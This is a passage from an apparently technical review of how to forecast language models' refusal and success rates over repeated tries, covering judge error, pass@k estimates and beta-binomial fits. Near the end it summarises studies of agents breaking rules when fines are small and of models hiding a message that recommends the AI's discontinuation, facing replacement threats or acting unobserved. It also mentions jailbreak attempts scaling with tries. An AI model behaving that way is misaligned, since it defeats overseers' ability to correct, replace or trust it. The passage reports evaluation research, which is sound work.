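The same model is therefore closer to all-or-nothing at a low temperature than at a high one. Pooling responses across temperatures can also produce intermediate refusal rates that don't occur at any single temperature. If a model always refused a request at temperature 0 and always complied at 1.0, its pooled rate would be in between, but a user at either setting would see consistent behaviour. Anyone forecasting a deployed model should use responses from the temperature at which it will run.

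At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next fragment of text, so all five responses should be identical. For Llama they were identical on 73.4% of prompts, and for Qwen 2.5 on only 17.6%. Larsen says the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, which can change a word and then everything after it.

Some of the variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips occurred because the judge labelled identical texts differently. Even if a judge mislabelled only 1% of refusals at random, 18% of prompts that a model refused all 20 times would appear to have at least one compliance. Larsen's judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and to 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses.

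Two models, Llama and Qwen 2.5, had a second judge. Keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered their flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this 9.3-point drop isn't an estimate of judge error, because the filter also removes responses that really were borderline and keeps any mistakes that both judges made.

### Forcing partial answers into two classes

Judge errors and pooling samples across temperatures mostly make refusal look less all-or-nothing than it is. Reducing three labels to two can make it look more all-or-nothing. In Larsen's data, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% with three labels to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusal. The share of unstable prompts falls from 10.2% to about 5% either way.

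Suppose a model always gives a cautious half-answer to some request, neither refusing nor fully complying. If the only labels are "refusal" and "compliance", its compliance rate is exactly 0% or 100%, and the request adds to one of the peaks. If the model alternates between half-answers and refusals, its compliance rate is in the middle when half-answers count as compliance and zero when they count as refusals.

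Partial compliance was common in the biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, making up 15.8% of responses across all 19 models. Another 52.8% of responses complied fully, 29.1% refused directly, and the remaining 2.4% were indirect refusals or non-responses. So about 82% of responses were at the two ends, even on a five-step scale. Some models gave many more partial answers than others. The next table covers five models on the riskiest third of the prompts, which concern toxins and dangerous pathogens.

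| Model | Full compliance | Partial | Indirect refusal | Direct refusal | Non-responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 64.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Grok and Gemini fully complied equally often, but most of Grok's other responses were refusals, while most of Gemini's were partial answers. Gemini's refusal rate is 17% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 84% if everything short of full compliance does. A predictor trained on one definition would predict poorly under the other. Smaller differences in definition also change the rate. Weidener and colleagues count direct and indirect refusals in their results, which gives GPT-5.4 Mini a rate of 42.1%,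 but their methods section defines refusals as direct refusals and non-responses, which would give 31.0%.

These percentages are averages over prompts, so they can't show whether a model treats the same prompt the same way every time. A comparison of two Claude versions is more useful for that. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused 75.0% of the time over the full set of prompts. In 703 pairs of responses, one from each version to the same prompt, the two versions disagreed only six times. If both had refused every prompt 75% of the time, they would have disagreed about 264 times.

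Six disagreements also put a limit on how much chance there is within prompts. At most about 2% of the variance in these models' refusals can come from chance differences between responses to the same prompt, compared with 19% in the running example. Both ends of the range are well populated, since a quarter of the responses weren't refusals. This is therefore much stronger evidence of two peaks than Larsen's data. (A study in which models forecast their own refusals also found almost no requests in the middle of the range.)

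The next version, Opus 4.7, refused in 112 matched pairs where Opus 4.6 had not, and in one pair only Opus 4.6 refused. The increase came from 23 prompts with five responses each, so almost all of their 115 responses changed from non-refusal to refusal. A forecast that only raised every prompt's refusal rate slightly would have missed this pattern.

The all-or-nothing pattern may come from a separate filter rather than the language model itself. A filter that examines only the prompt would tend to make the same decision every time, however random the model is. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models had the same stated reason, which they take as a sign of a few fixed refusal templates. Some of these refusals may come from such a filter. Users would see the same result whether the filter or the model refused, but a change to the filter could suddenly make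 old forecasts wrong.

For some analyses, the researchers also gave each prompt the most common label among its five responses. A prompt refused three times out of five then counts as a refusal, which hides intermediate refusal rates, so only the response-level data are evidence about the shape of the distribution. The models were recent when the team tested them in May 2026, but newer versions have since come out.

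### Agents that decide whether to follow a rule

All-or-nothing behaviour isn't limited to refusals. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models play a purchasing assistant at an invented company. The assistant's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and a colleague then asked which of five suppliers of printer toner to choose. Two of the suppliers had the relevant environmental certificate but cost nearly twice as much as the others. Choosing either of them counted as following the rule. (The paper calls this compliance, but it isn't the same as complying with a user's request.)

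The researchers worded the rule as a command, as neutral information or as something optional, and combined each wording with no fine or a small, medium or large one. Each of the 144 cells pairs one model with one situation, and they ran each cell 25 times. The published rates give the following counts.

| Wording of the rule | Cells at exactly 0% | Exactly 100% | From 20% to 80% | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
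| Command | 0 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Information | 1 | 10 | 16 | 21 |
| Optional | 5 | 6 | 22 | 15 |

Of the 144 cells, 54 were at 0% or 100% and 42 were between 20% and 80%. Behaviour was close to all-or-nothing when the rule was a command, and much less so when it was optional. In a further experiment, which used the neutral wording and added a board policy that put cost first, half of the 48 cells were at exactly 0%. The shape of the distribution therefore depends on the situations tested as well as on the models.

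The same model can also be all-or-nothing under one condition and mixed under another. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when given a command and no fine, but 34% of the time with a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced. The rate was 86% with a medium fine and 100% with a large one. Okamoto and colleagues think that mentioning a small fine makes the model treat it as a price worth paying to break the rule.

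With 25 successes in 25 trials, a 95% interval for a cell's true rate runs from about 87% to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues used Wilson intervals because many of their cells had the same outcome in every trial, and the usual textbook formula gives such cells an interval of zero width.

Two other features of the design affect the shape of the distribution in opposite directions. The researchers excluded trials in which the model named no supplier (12.7% of the total for Nemotron 3 Super), which, like relabelling half-answers, can move a cell to exactly 0% or 100%. They also shuffled the suppliers in each trial, so if a model always followed the rule with some orderings and never with others, its cell would show an intermediate rate even though the model behaved consistently with each ordering. None of the twelve models is among today's strongest.

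### When one answer affects the next

In the experiments so far, each trial starts afresh. An agent that keeps notes can behave differently, because its earlier answers become part of its later instructions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies this with factual errors. The agent starts with ten notes about an invented fact, nine of which are false. At each step it retrieves eight notes at random, answers a question about the fact, and saves its answer as a new note. After 150 steps, the researchers measure the share of notes that are false.

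In the first 15 runs, eight ended with at most 31% false notes and seven with at least 51%. In a larger experiment with 220 runs, eight ended between 31% and 51%, compared with about 45 expected from an even spread. The two clusters were also much less equal in size, with 39 runs in the lower one and 173 in the upper. The first 15 runs used only three random seeds, and runs with the same seed tend to end alike. Based on Chen and colleagues' estimate of that similarity, 15 such runs contain about as much information as four independent ones.

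Each note is either true or false, but that alone is not enough to produce the two clusters. The researchers tested this by replacing the model with a coin that produced a false note 30% of the time, regardless of the existing notes. The final share of false notes was between 35% and 50% in 38% of those runs, compared with 3% of the runs with real models.

Feedback causes this, because the more false notes the agent retrieves, the more likely it is to write another. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, the agent retrieved seven false notes out of eight at the first step. It then wrote the truth in one run, which ended with 7% false notes, and the falsehood in the other, which ended with 99%.

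If refusals fed back in the same way, an agent's runs could be all-or-nothing even if its first answer was close to a coin toss. A binomial model that treated the 150 answers in a run as independent would then predict far too many mixed runs. The average over runs is also a poor guide to any single run, since only 8.2% of the 220 runs ended close to it, by a standard set in advance. However, the experiment did not measure refusal, and it mostly used small models at temperature 0. With the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 20 runs ended in the upper cluster.

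### Counting the prompts above a threshold

Kher and colleagues give a method for estimating how many prompts have refusal rates near 0 or 1 in ordinary refusal tests with separate responses. Their paper extends a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues. Each prompt's refusal rate has a beta prior, which the responses update. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, for example, r refusals in n responses produce a Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r) posterior, which gives the probability that the prompt's true rate is above a chosen threshold. Adding these probabilities over all the prompts gives the expected number above the threshold. That number follows a Poisson binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a set of coin flips with different biases.

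With that prior, ten refusals in ten samples give a 69% probability that the prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, and twenty in twenty give 85%. If a model refused each of 100 prompts ten times out of ten, the expected number with refusal rates above 95% would therefore be about 69. This estimate is cautious because the method treats each prompt separately, so consistent refusals on 99 prompts don't affect the estimate for the last one. A hierarchical model, such as the beta-binomial, would use that information.

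Kher and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024, 100 harmful requests from a collection called JailbreakBench. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time. The researchers compared this with a single run in which the model always gave its most likely output. The number of requests with refusal rates above 95% was almost certainly lower than the number refused in that run, with less than a 1 in 100 million chance that it was as high.

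The contrast was clearer on tasks other than refusal. On GAIA, a set of web research questions, GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in a single run, but its success rate over repeated runs was above 90% on only about six. In another test, a judge compared two models' replies to 80 prompts. It preferred the first model on 41 of them in a single run, nearly a tie. Over repeated runs, the first model won more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, the second did so on about 20, and neither won consistently on the rest. On 15 simulated household tasks, the agent failed four in a single run but solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 attempts.

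Part of the gap between single and repeated runs comes from how the two measures are defined. An agent that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will usually pass a single run, but the question shouldn't count as one it passes more than 90% of the time. The GAIA result still shows that repeated outcomes aren't always near 0% or 100%. Web research seems much less all-or-nothing than refusal, although these tests used different models.

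### How many responses each prompt needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a prompt with a 50% compliance rate from one with a 5% rate. A simple method is to collect n responses and call the rate 50% if at least c of them comply. The binomial formula gives the error rates.

| Responses | Compliances needed to call it 50% | 50% prompts called 5% | 5% prompts called 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
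| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| 11 | 3 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 17 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Keeping both error rates below 5% takes at least 11 responses per prompt, and keeping both below 1% takes at least 17. Low error rates matter more when prompts with intermediate refusal rates are rare. In a set with 95 prompts refused 5% of the time and five refused 50% of the time, a test with three responses per prompt would label about 18 prompts as 50%, and about 13 or 14 of those labels would be wrong. With 11 responses per prompt, it would find nearly all five of the 50% prompts and mislabel one or two of the others.

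Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for finding the most common label, which is easier than estimating the compliance rate. For Llama, a sample of one response had the same majority label as all 20 on 92.5% of prompts, a sample of three on 95.1% and a sample of ten on 97.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same 20 responses. The majority label also gives little information about the compliance rate, since prompts with rates of 0% and 30% both have a majority of refusals.

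Telling a very low rate from zero takes many more responses. Ruling out a 5% compliance rate at the usual 5% significance level takes 59 refusals in a row, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. An evaluator can save responses by sending every prompt a few times and then concentrating on the uncertain ones. Kher and colleagues' software does this automatically by choosing the prompt whose next response should reduce the uncertainty most. On JailbreakBench, this saved almost no responses when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, because most prompts needed many refusals to confirm that they were above it. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of the responses.

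These calculations assume independent responses, a fixed temperature and correct labels. If a judge mislabels 2% of refusals as compliance, a prompt that the model always refuses will appear to have a 2% compliance rate, however many responses the evaluator collects.

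## Tests on unseen trials: predicting repeated success and failure

Ruling out a 1% compliance rate takes 299 refusals in a row, more than most evaluators can collect for every prompt. Instead, they can sample each prompt a few times, fit a model of how the rates vary across prompts, and use it to forecast the results of a much longer run. Researchers test these forecasts by sampling many more times. Most tests use maths or coding questions, where success means a correct answer, but a few use harmful requests, where success means the target model complied.

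### Two formulas for repeated tries

If tries are independent, a prompt with success rate θ fails k times in a row with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ and succeeds k times in a row with probability θᵏ. Averaging over prompts gives two rates:

At-least-once rate = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ᵏ]

Every-time rate = E[θᵏ]

Here E means the average over the distribution of θ. Papers usually write these rates as pass@k and passᵏ. Milletarì and Kundu describe pass@k as testing whether retries can turn failure into success, and passᵏ as testing whether success is reproducible.

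When k is 1, both rates equal the mean. When k is 2, they are 2E[θ] − E[θ²] and E[θ²], so they also depend on the variance, and each further try adds a higher moment. In the running example, both rates start at 0.30. The first rises to 0.34 after two tries and 0.48 after ten, while the second falls to 0.26 and then 0.15.

An evaluator with n responses per prompt can estimate both rates without a model as long as k is no larger than n. Five responses, for example, are too few for k = 60. If r of the n responses succeed, the share of possible sets of k responses with no success is C(n − r, k)/C(n, k), and the share with only successes is C(r, k)/C(n, k). Averaged over prompts, these *combinatorial* estimates are unbiased.

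The *naive* estimate can be computed for any k. It treats r/n as the prompt's true rate and puts it into the formulas. With few responses, its forecasts can be badly wrong, because it predicts that a prompt with no successes in five responses will never succeed. The table shows what would happen in the running example with five responses per prompt and a forecast for 60 tries.

| Forecast for 60 tries | At least once | Every time |
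|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.887 | 0.004 |
| Naive, from five responses | 0.399 | 0.209 |
| Beta-binomial with the right mean and variance | 0.486 | 0.145 |
| Uniform predictor | practically 1 | practically 0 |

The beta-binomial model improves on the naive estimate but is still far from the true value, because it gives too many prompts rates so close to 0 or 1 that 60 tries make little difference. Whether a beta distribution forecasts well therefore depends on how the rates are distributed.

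### Using five or ten trials to predict sixty

Tironi and colleagues tested such forecasts on 104 groups, each with one model and one benchmark. Eighty groups pair 20 open models with four maths competitions of 30 questions each. Another 20 use newer maths competitions with 30 to 53 questions. The last four use 3,600 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. Every question has 80 recorded trials.

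The researchers fitted a mixture of beta distributions to the counts from the first 5 or 10 trials. They chose between one and four components with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs fit against the number of parameters. The fitted mixture gives both rates directly for any k, since for a single beta distribution the every-time rate is B(a + k, b)/B(a, b) and the chance of k straight failures is B(a, b + k)/B(a, b). They then compared the forecasts with combinatorial estimates from all 80 trials. Those 80 include the trials used for fitting, so the test isn't completely held out, but 70 or 75 of them are new.

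The next table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, of forecasts for 60 tries.

| Questions | Trials per question | At least once: naive | At least once: mixture | Every time: naive | Every time: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 20 models | 5 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| | 10 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Newer maths | 5 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| | 10 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 6.9 |
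| SuperGPQA | 5 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| | 10 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 1.6 |

The mixture has the smaller error in every row. For the every-time rate, the mixture with ten trials was about as accurate as the naive estimate with 30. The gains are largest on SuperGPQA, which has far more questions per fit but also differs from the other benchmarks in its models and difficulty.

When k was no larger than the number of trials, the combinatorial estimate beat the mixture on all three collections, and even the naive estimate beat it on the two maths collections. On the newer maths questions, for example, the average error in the every-time rate was 1.1 points for the combinatorial estimate, 1.9 for the naive estimate and 2.3 for the mixture. With 60 trials per question, the naive estimate was also more accurate than the mixture for the at-least-once rate over 60 tries on both maths collections.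 Tironi and colleagues recommend the combinatorial estimate when there are enough trials for it, and the mixture for longer runs.

They also calculated 95% intervals for 20 models on one competition, using five trials per question. All 60 intervals, three per model, contained the reference value, but they were 25 to 30 points wide on average. This full coverage is less impressive because the intervals allow for chance in which questions are in the benchmark, whereas the reference value comes from the same 30 questions.

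### Why one component was usually enough

A single beta distribution had the best BIC in 95% of the fits, including every SuperGPQA fit with five trials. Most of the improvement over the naive estimate therefore came from estimating one distribution for all questions together, not from using several components.

This doesn't show that the success rates really followed a single beta distribution. A second component adds three parameters, and with 30 questions BIC favours it only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 5.1. In the running example, with five responses per prompt, the correct two-group model has a log-likelihood only about 0.05 per prompt higher than the best single beta, or 1.5 over 30 prompts, so BIC would usually favour one component. With 3,600 prompts the threshold is 12.3 and the gain is about 180, so BIC would easily favour two. On SuperGPQA, three quarters of the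 fits with 35 or more trials had at least two components.

How much error comes from missing the second group depends on how tight the groups are. In the running example, a single beta distribution fitted to five responses per prompt would get the at-least-once rate wrong by more than 30 points. The errors in the real tests were 2 to 10 points, which suggests that success rates on these questions are spread more smoothly, though refusal rates may not be.

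### Measuring a whole distribution across prompt wordings

Tironi and colleagues also used the mixture to estimate how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording of its instructions. Each *template*, one wording of the instructions, takes the place of a prompt, and its accuracy over a benchmark's questions serves as θ. The researchers had complete results for 100 to 265 templates per test but gave each method only a small sample of the answers. They then measured how far the estimated distribution of accuracies was from the real one.

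Their measure was the Wasserstein distance. For rates on a line, it compares the two distributions quantile by quantile and averages the gaps:

W = ∫₀¹ |G⁻¹(u) − F⁻¹(u)| du,

where G⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the estimated distribution lies, and F⁻¹(u) is the same for the real one. In the running example, the uniform predictor's distance from the true compliance rates is 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.63, or 37.8 percentage points. The two-group predictor's distance is zero.

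The main comparison was with an *item-response model*, a method from educational testing that estimates an effect for each template and each question and uses both to predict correctness. A second version also uses outside information, such as numerical summaries of the text. The table shows Wasserstein distances in percentage points on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Answers seen | Item-response | Item-response with text information | Beta mixture |
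|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| | 1,500 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| BBH | 300 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| | 1,500 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| LMentry | 300 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| | 1,500 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The mixture beat the plain item-response model at every sample size. The item-response model with text information beat the mixture on BBH at every sample size, and on MMLU with 900 or more answers. With 300 answers, the mixture's error was largest on LMentry, where 300 answers is little more than one per template, too few to reveal much about spread.

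The Wasserstein distance compares sorted values, so a small distance doesn't show that anyone can tell which templates are good.

### Where the power law comes from

Forecasts for thousands of tries depend almost entirely on the prompts with the lowest success rates. For a prompt with success rate θ, the chance of k straight failures shrinks exponentially, as (1 − θ)ᵏ. Yet experiments on maths problems and on jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) found that the average over prompts shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained this difference by working out how the average depends on the prompts with the lowest success rates.

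The answer is in the distribution of θ near zero. Suppose its density there is close to Cθᵃ⁻¹, as it is for a beta distribution with parameter a. When θ is small, (1 − θ)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᶿ, so for large k the average failure rate is approximately

∫ Cθᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵏᶿ dθ = CΓ(a)k⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent is therefore a. After k tries, the prompts that are still failing are mostly those with rates below about 1/k, and the share of such prompts shrinks as k⁻ᵃ. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in k requires a density of this form near zero. (They state both results for minus the log of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.)

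By the same reasoning, the density near 1 controls consistency. For a beta distribution, the every-time rate shrinks as k⁻ᵇ.

The theory also explains the exception of Llama 3 8B, whose failures on harmful requests fell faster than any power law because the attackers got past its refusals on every prompt within the number of tries they had. No prompt had a success rate low enough to form the slow tail. The running example has no such prompts either, since its lowest compliance rate is at least 3%. After 1,000 tries, the model would have complied at least once with practically every prompt. But the beta-binomial model with the same mean and variance has an a of only 0.07, so it predicts that doubling the number of tries removes just 5% of the remaining failures, and that after 1,000 tries there would still be no compliance on 42% of prompts.

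Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the exponent by first estimating the distribution of θ and then deriving the power law from it. On simulated data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of that of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the at-least-once rates on a log-log plot.

### Repairing the fit

Several of the same researchers soon found problems with both methods. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that the straight-line method treats the rates at different values of k as separate observations, although they all come from the same responses. The rates also differ in precision, and a power law may hold only at values of k far larger than the sample allows. Some of the lines predicted success rates above 100%.

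The distribution method turned each count into a fraction and sorted the fractions into bins, because a beta density breaks down at exactly zero. The binning put too much weight on low success rates, so the forecasts for many tries were too low. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model to the counts. This model needs no bins because it assigns an ordinary probability to zero successes.

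They also changed the sampling to favour hard problems, because easy ones contribute almost nothing to failures over 1,000 tries. Their procedure always picks the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by picking the one with the fewest tries. The beta-binomial fit remains valid because the choice depends only on results already seen.

A simulation separates the effect of the beta-binomial fit from that of sampling focused on hard problems. It used 256 responses in total, across 64 problems with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, to forecast results for 1,000 tries. With equal sampling, the root mean squared error was about 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. With focused sampling, the errors were 5 and 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the new fit. Because an even spread is a beta distribution, the simulation tests the fitting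 but not the assumption that success rates follow a beta distribution.

The tests on real models used coding problems, maths problems and harmful requests from AdvBench, with 10,000 recorded tries for each. The new forecasts were generally the closest to the real at-least-once rates. The AdvBench results are the most direct evidence here about refusal, but they cover only the chance of at least one success, not the chance of compliance every time.

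Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may forecast wrongly even with unlimited data, because the true rates may not follow a beta distribution. In another of their simulations, half the problems had a success rate of 30% and half could never be solved. With equal sampling, the model couldn't distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones and forecast too many successes. They also tried adding a separate group with a rate of exactly zero. A refusal study might need such a group for prompts that a filter always blocks.

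### What a fixed number of tries can't settle

A more basic problem is that n responses per prompt determine only the first n moments of the success rates, while longer runs depend on higher moments. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) constructs two sets of success rates, one spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other concentrated on a few dozen values. Both produce the same distribution of success counts for 64 responses per prompt, so adding more prompts with 64 responses each cannot distinguish them. Yet the chance that all k tries fail is 1/(k + 1) for the even set and eventually falls exponentially for the other.

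They then measured the ambiguity in four sets of real results, each with 10,000 responses per problem. They treated the observed success rates as true and asked what an evaluator could learn from 16 responses per problem and an unlimited supply of similar problems. Among the failure rates after 1,000 tries that fitted the same counts, the highest was 1.5 times the lowest in the least ambiguous set and over 2,600 times the lowest in the most ambiguous.

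A simple bound requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a share q₀ of prompts have no successes in n tries, the share with none in a longer run of k tries lies between q₀ᵏᐟⁿ and q₀. In the running example, q₀ is 0.516 for ten tries, so the at-least-once rate for 60 tries must lie between 0.484 and 0.981. The true value is 0.887, and the beta-binomial forecast of 0.486 is barely inside the range. Using all the counts instead of only the zeros would narrow the range. With a small set of prompts, the evaluator also has to allow for error in q₀.

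Singh and Singh found one large failure of the beta-binomial model, on a set of 127 school maths problems. The AI model under test solved 126 of them more than 20% of the time, and solved the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. The beta-binomial forecast understated the failure rate after 1,000 tries by a factor of at least 85. On the other three sets, its forecasts were somewhat too high.

These results are compatible with the small errors Tironi and colleagues report. Their forecasts covered 60 tries instead of 1,000, and they measured errors in percentage points. The failure rate on the school maths problems is only about 0.2% after 1,000 tries, so an 85-fold error amounts to about 0.2 points. The right measure depends on whether someone cares about the average over prompts or the one prompt that behaves differently.

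### Judges that are all right or all wrong

All-or-nothing behaviour also affects the AI judges that label responses. Evaluators sometimes collect several judgments of each response and take a majority vote. If the errors were independent, voting would remove most of them. Eleven judgments that are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 92% of the time. But if all eleven are right on 70% of the cases and wrong on the rest, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judgment.

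Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, collected up to eleven judgments per case from each of five language models on eleven datasets, covering tasks such as spotting made-up facts and choosing the better of two answers. The counts of correct judgments per case had peaks near all wrong and all correct, which is close to the all-or-nothing pattern. A binomial model predicted that the error rate of the majority vote would keep falling as judges were added, but the actual rate stayed about the same.

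The researchers replaced the binomial with a mixture of two beta-binomials, one for easy cases and one for hard ones. They fitted it to about 50 labelled cases per dataset, then compared the predicted error rate of the majority vote with the real one. The average gap was 9.8 to 15.0 percentage points with the binomial, depending on the language model, and 6.4 to 8.6 with the mixture. The binomial was better in four of the 55 combinations of model and dataset. The clearest case was Llama-3.3-70B on RewardBench, where the binomial's gap was 8.4 points and the mixture's was 11.3.

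The study gives stronger evidence for two groups of cases than for the beta shape within each group. The fitting procedure sets a and b for each component to the numbers of correct and wrong judgments assigned to it. With 50 cases and eleven judges, these numbers add up to 550 over the two components, so each beta distribution is narrow enough to be almost a single rate. The fitted model is therefore close to the two-group predictor. For refusal tests, the study implies that asking the same judge again may not correct its mistakes.

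### Correcting forecasts for new questions

A predictor often has to forecast repeated tries on a prompt that nobody has sampled yet. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) does this for maths questions with a limit on response length. Each response is correct, incorrect, or unfinished at the limit. The paper's model predicts the chance of each outcome from the text of a question, for any limit up to 4,096 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model writes).

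The formula 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ forecasts the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries, where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer on a single try. It assumes that all questions with the same prediction have the same success rate. If their rates vary around p, the formula overstates the at-least-once rate, as the uniform predictor does in the running example. The researchers therefore treated each question's rate as a draw from a beta distribution. They based its mean on p, after correcting for systematic errors, and estimated its spread from ten responses to each of 1,400 training questions. The table compares average forecasts with results for 1,387 new questions and ten models.

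| Token limit | Uncorrected forecast | Corrected forecast | Observed at-least-once rate in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.098 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 256 | 0.406 | 0.103 | 0.105 |
| 512 | 0.901 | 0.521 | 0.514 |
| 1,024 | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.939 | 0.958 |

With a 512-token limit, the observed rate was 48% after five tries and 51% after ten. If every question had the same success rate, it would have risen to 73% after ten. Most questions at this limit must therefore have been either easy for a model or almost impossible.

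The experiment corrected the mean and allowed for spread at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also compared only averages over all the questions. The quality of the original prediction still mattered. When Jiang and colleagues removed the part of their model that describes how completion rates change as a response gets longer, the corrected forecasts missed by 6.4 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the full model.

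### What must hold for refusal

The formulas for repeated success require each try to be an independent draw with the same θ. This is plausible if someone sends the same request in a new conversation each time, with the same model and settings. It is much less plausible if they argue with the model after a refusal or rewrite the request using what they learned from the last attempt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks of this kind.

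Even on maths, continuing an attempt isn't always like making a new one. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, gave four models up to eight blocks of computing time on olympiad problems and tried to forecast the results from single blocks. Treating each block as a fresh try worked well for GPT-5.5, with a typical error of 2.4 solved attempts out of 171. For Claude Opus 4.8 the error was 7.2, because an unfinished attempt often contained a good idea that needed more time. A forecasting model that measured this effect separately cut the error to 2.9. A long conversation about a refused request may also build on what came before, so the at-least-once formula could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

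These tests also need more accurate labels than an ordinary refusal test does. Software can check most maths answers, but a judge has to decide whether a response complies. If the judge mislabels 1% of refusals at random, the share of always-refused prompts with at least one response marked as compliant rises from 18% in 20 tries to 45% in 60. Such errors also distort the fitted distribution close to zero, the part that determines long-run forecasts. Partial answers have a similar effect if the rule for classifying them changes between the short test and the long run.

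The prompts in the short test must also resemble those the forecast covers. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Results on requests that models are supposed to refuse are little help in predicting how models will respond to the borderline requests that ordinary users send.

The assumed distribution has to be accurate for rates near 0 and 1. A smooth beta distribution did well on the reasoning questions, but refusal rates may cluster tightly, or a filter may block some prompts every time. An evaluator can check this by sampling each prompt in a random subset as many times as the forecast covers.

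## Factorial experiments: predicting behaviour from features of the situation

Earlier responses to a prompt are little help in predicting behaviour when the situation changes, for example when an agent learns that its operators plan to replace it. A *factorial experiment* varies several features of a situation independently and measures how much each one affects behaviour. A predictor can then forecast behaviour under untested combinations of those features.

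*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind by the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers studied *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions that break norms or go against what people intended. They built 11 simulated workplaces, or environments, where a model might sort a chief executive's messages or review security alerts. In one, the unsanctioned act is hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it is failing to send an email that the user asked for, which resembles a refusal. The researchers ran 628,653 trials with 23 models, and GPT-5 labelled each trial as unsanctioned or not.

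Every trial drew the values of up to 12 factors at random. The researchers call six of them strategic, because they change what an agent pursuing its own goals would gain or risk:

- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the AI faces a threat such as replacement
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
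- whether its written reasoning is private

The non-strategic factors are instructions about misaligned behaviour, acting independently and how to reason; the amount of irrelevant material; the date; and the name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning.

The models behaved in unsanctioned ways in 21% of trials, but this rate doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. Early versions of the environments typically produced no cases, so the researchers changed them until cases appeared. They also favoured conditions they expected to provoke the behaviour, and included a goal conflict in 75% of trials. To avoid tuning the environments to one condition or model, they tested their changes on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They draw conclusions only about how the factors change the rate.

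### From factors to odds

The study's predictor is a Bayesian logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp[−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)])

The intercept b sets a baseline, and each value of factor Fᵢ has its own fitted number, cᵢ(Fᵢ). The odds, P/(1 − P), are exp[b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)]. Changing one factor from one value to another therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount, called the *odds ratio*, whatever the other factors are.

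The institute's summary, UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, puts the effects of a stated goal and of a goal conflict at roughly 1.5 each. What an odds ratio of 1.5 does to the rate depends on where the rate starts:

| Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
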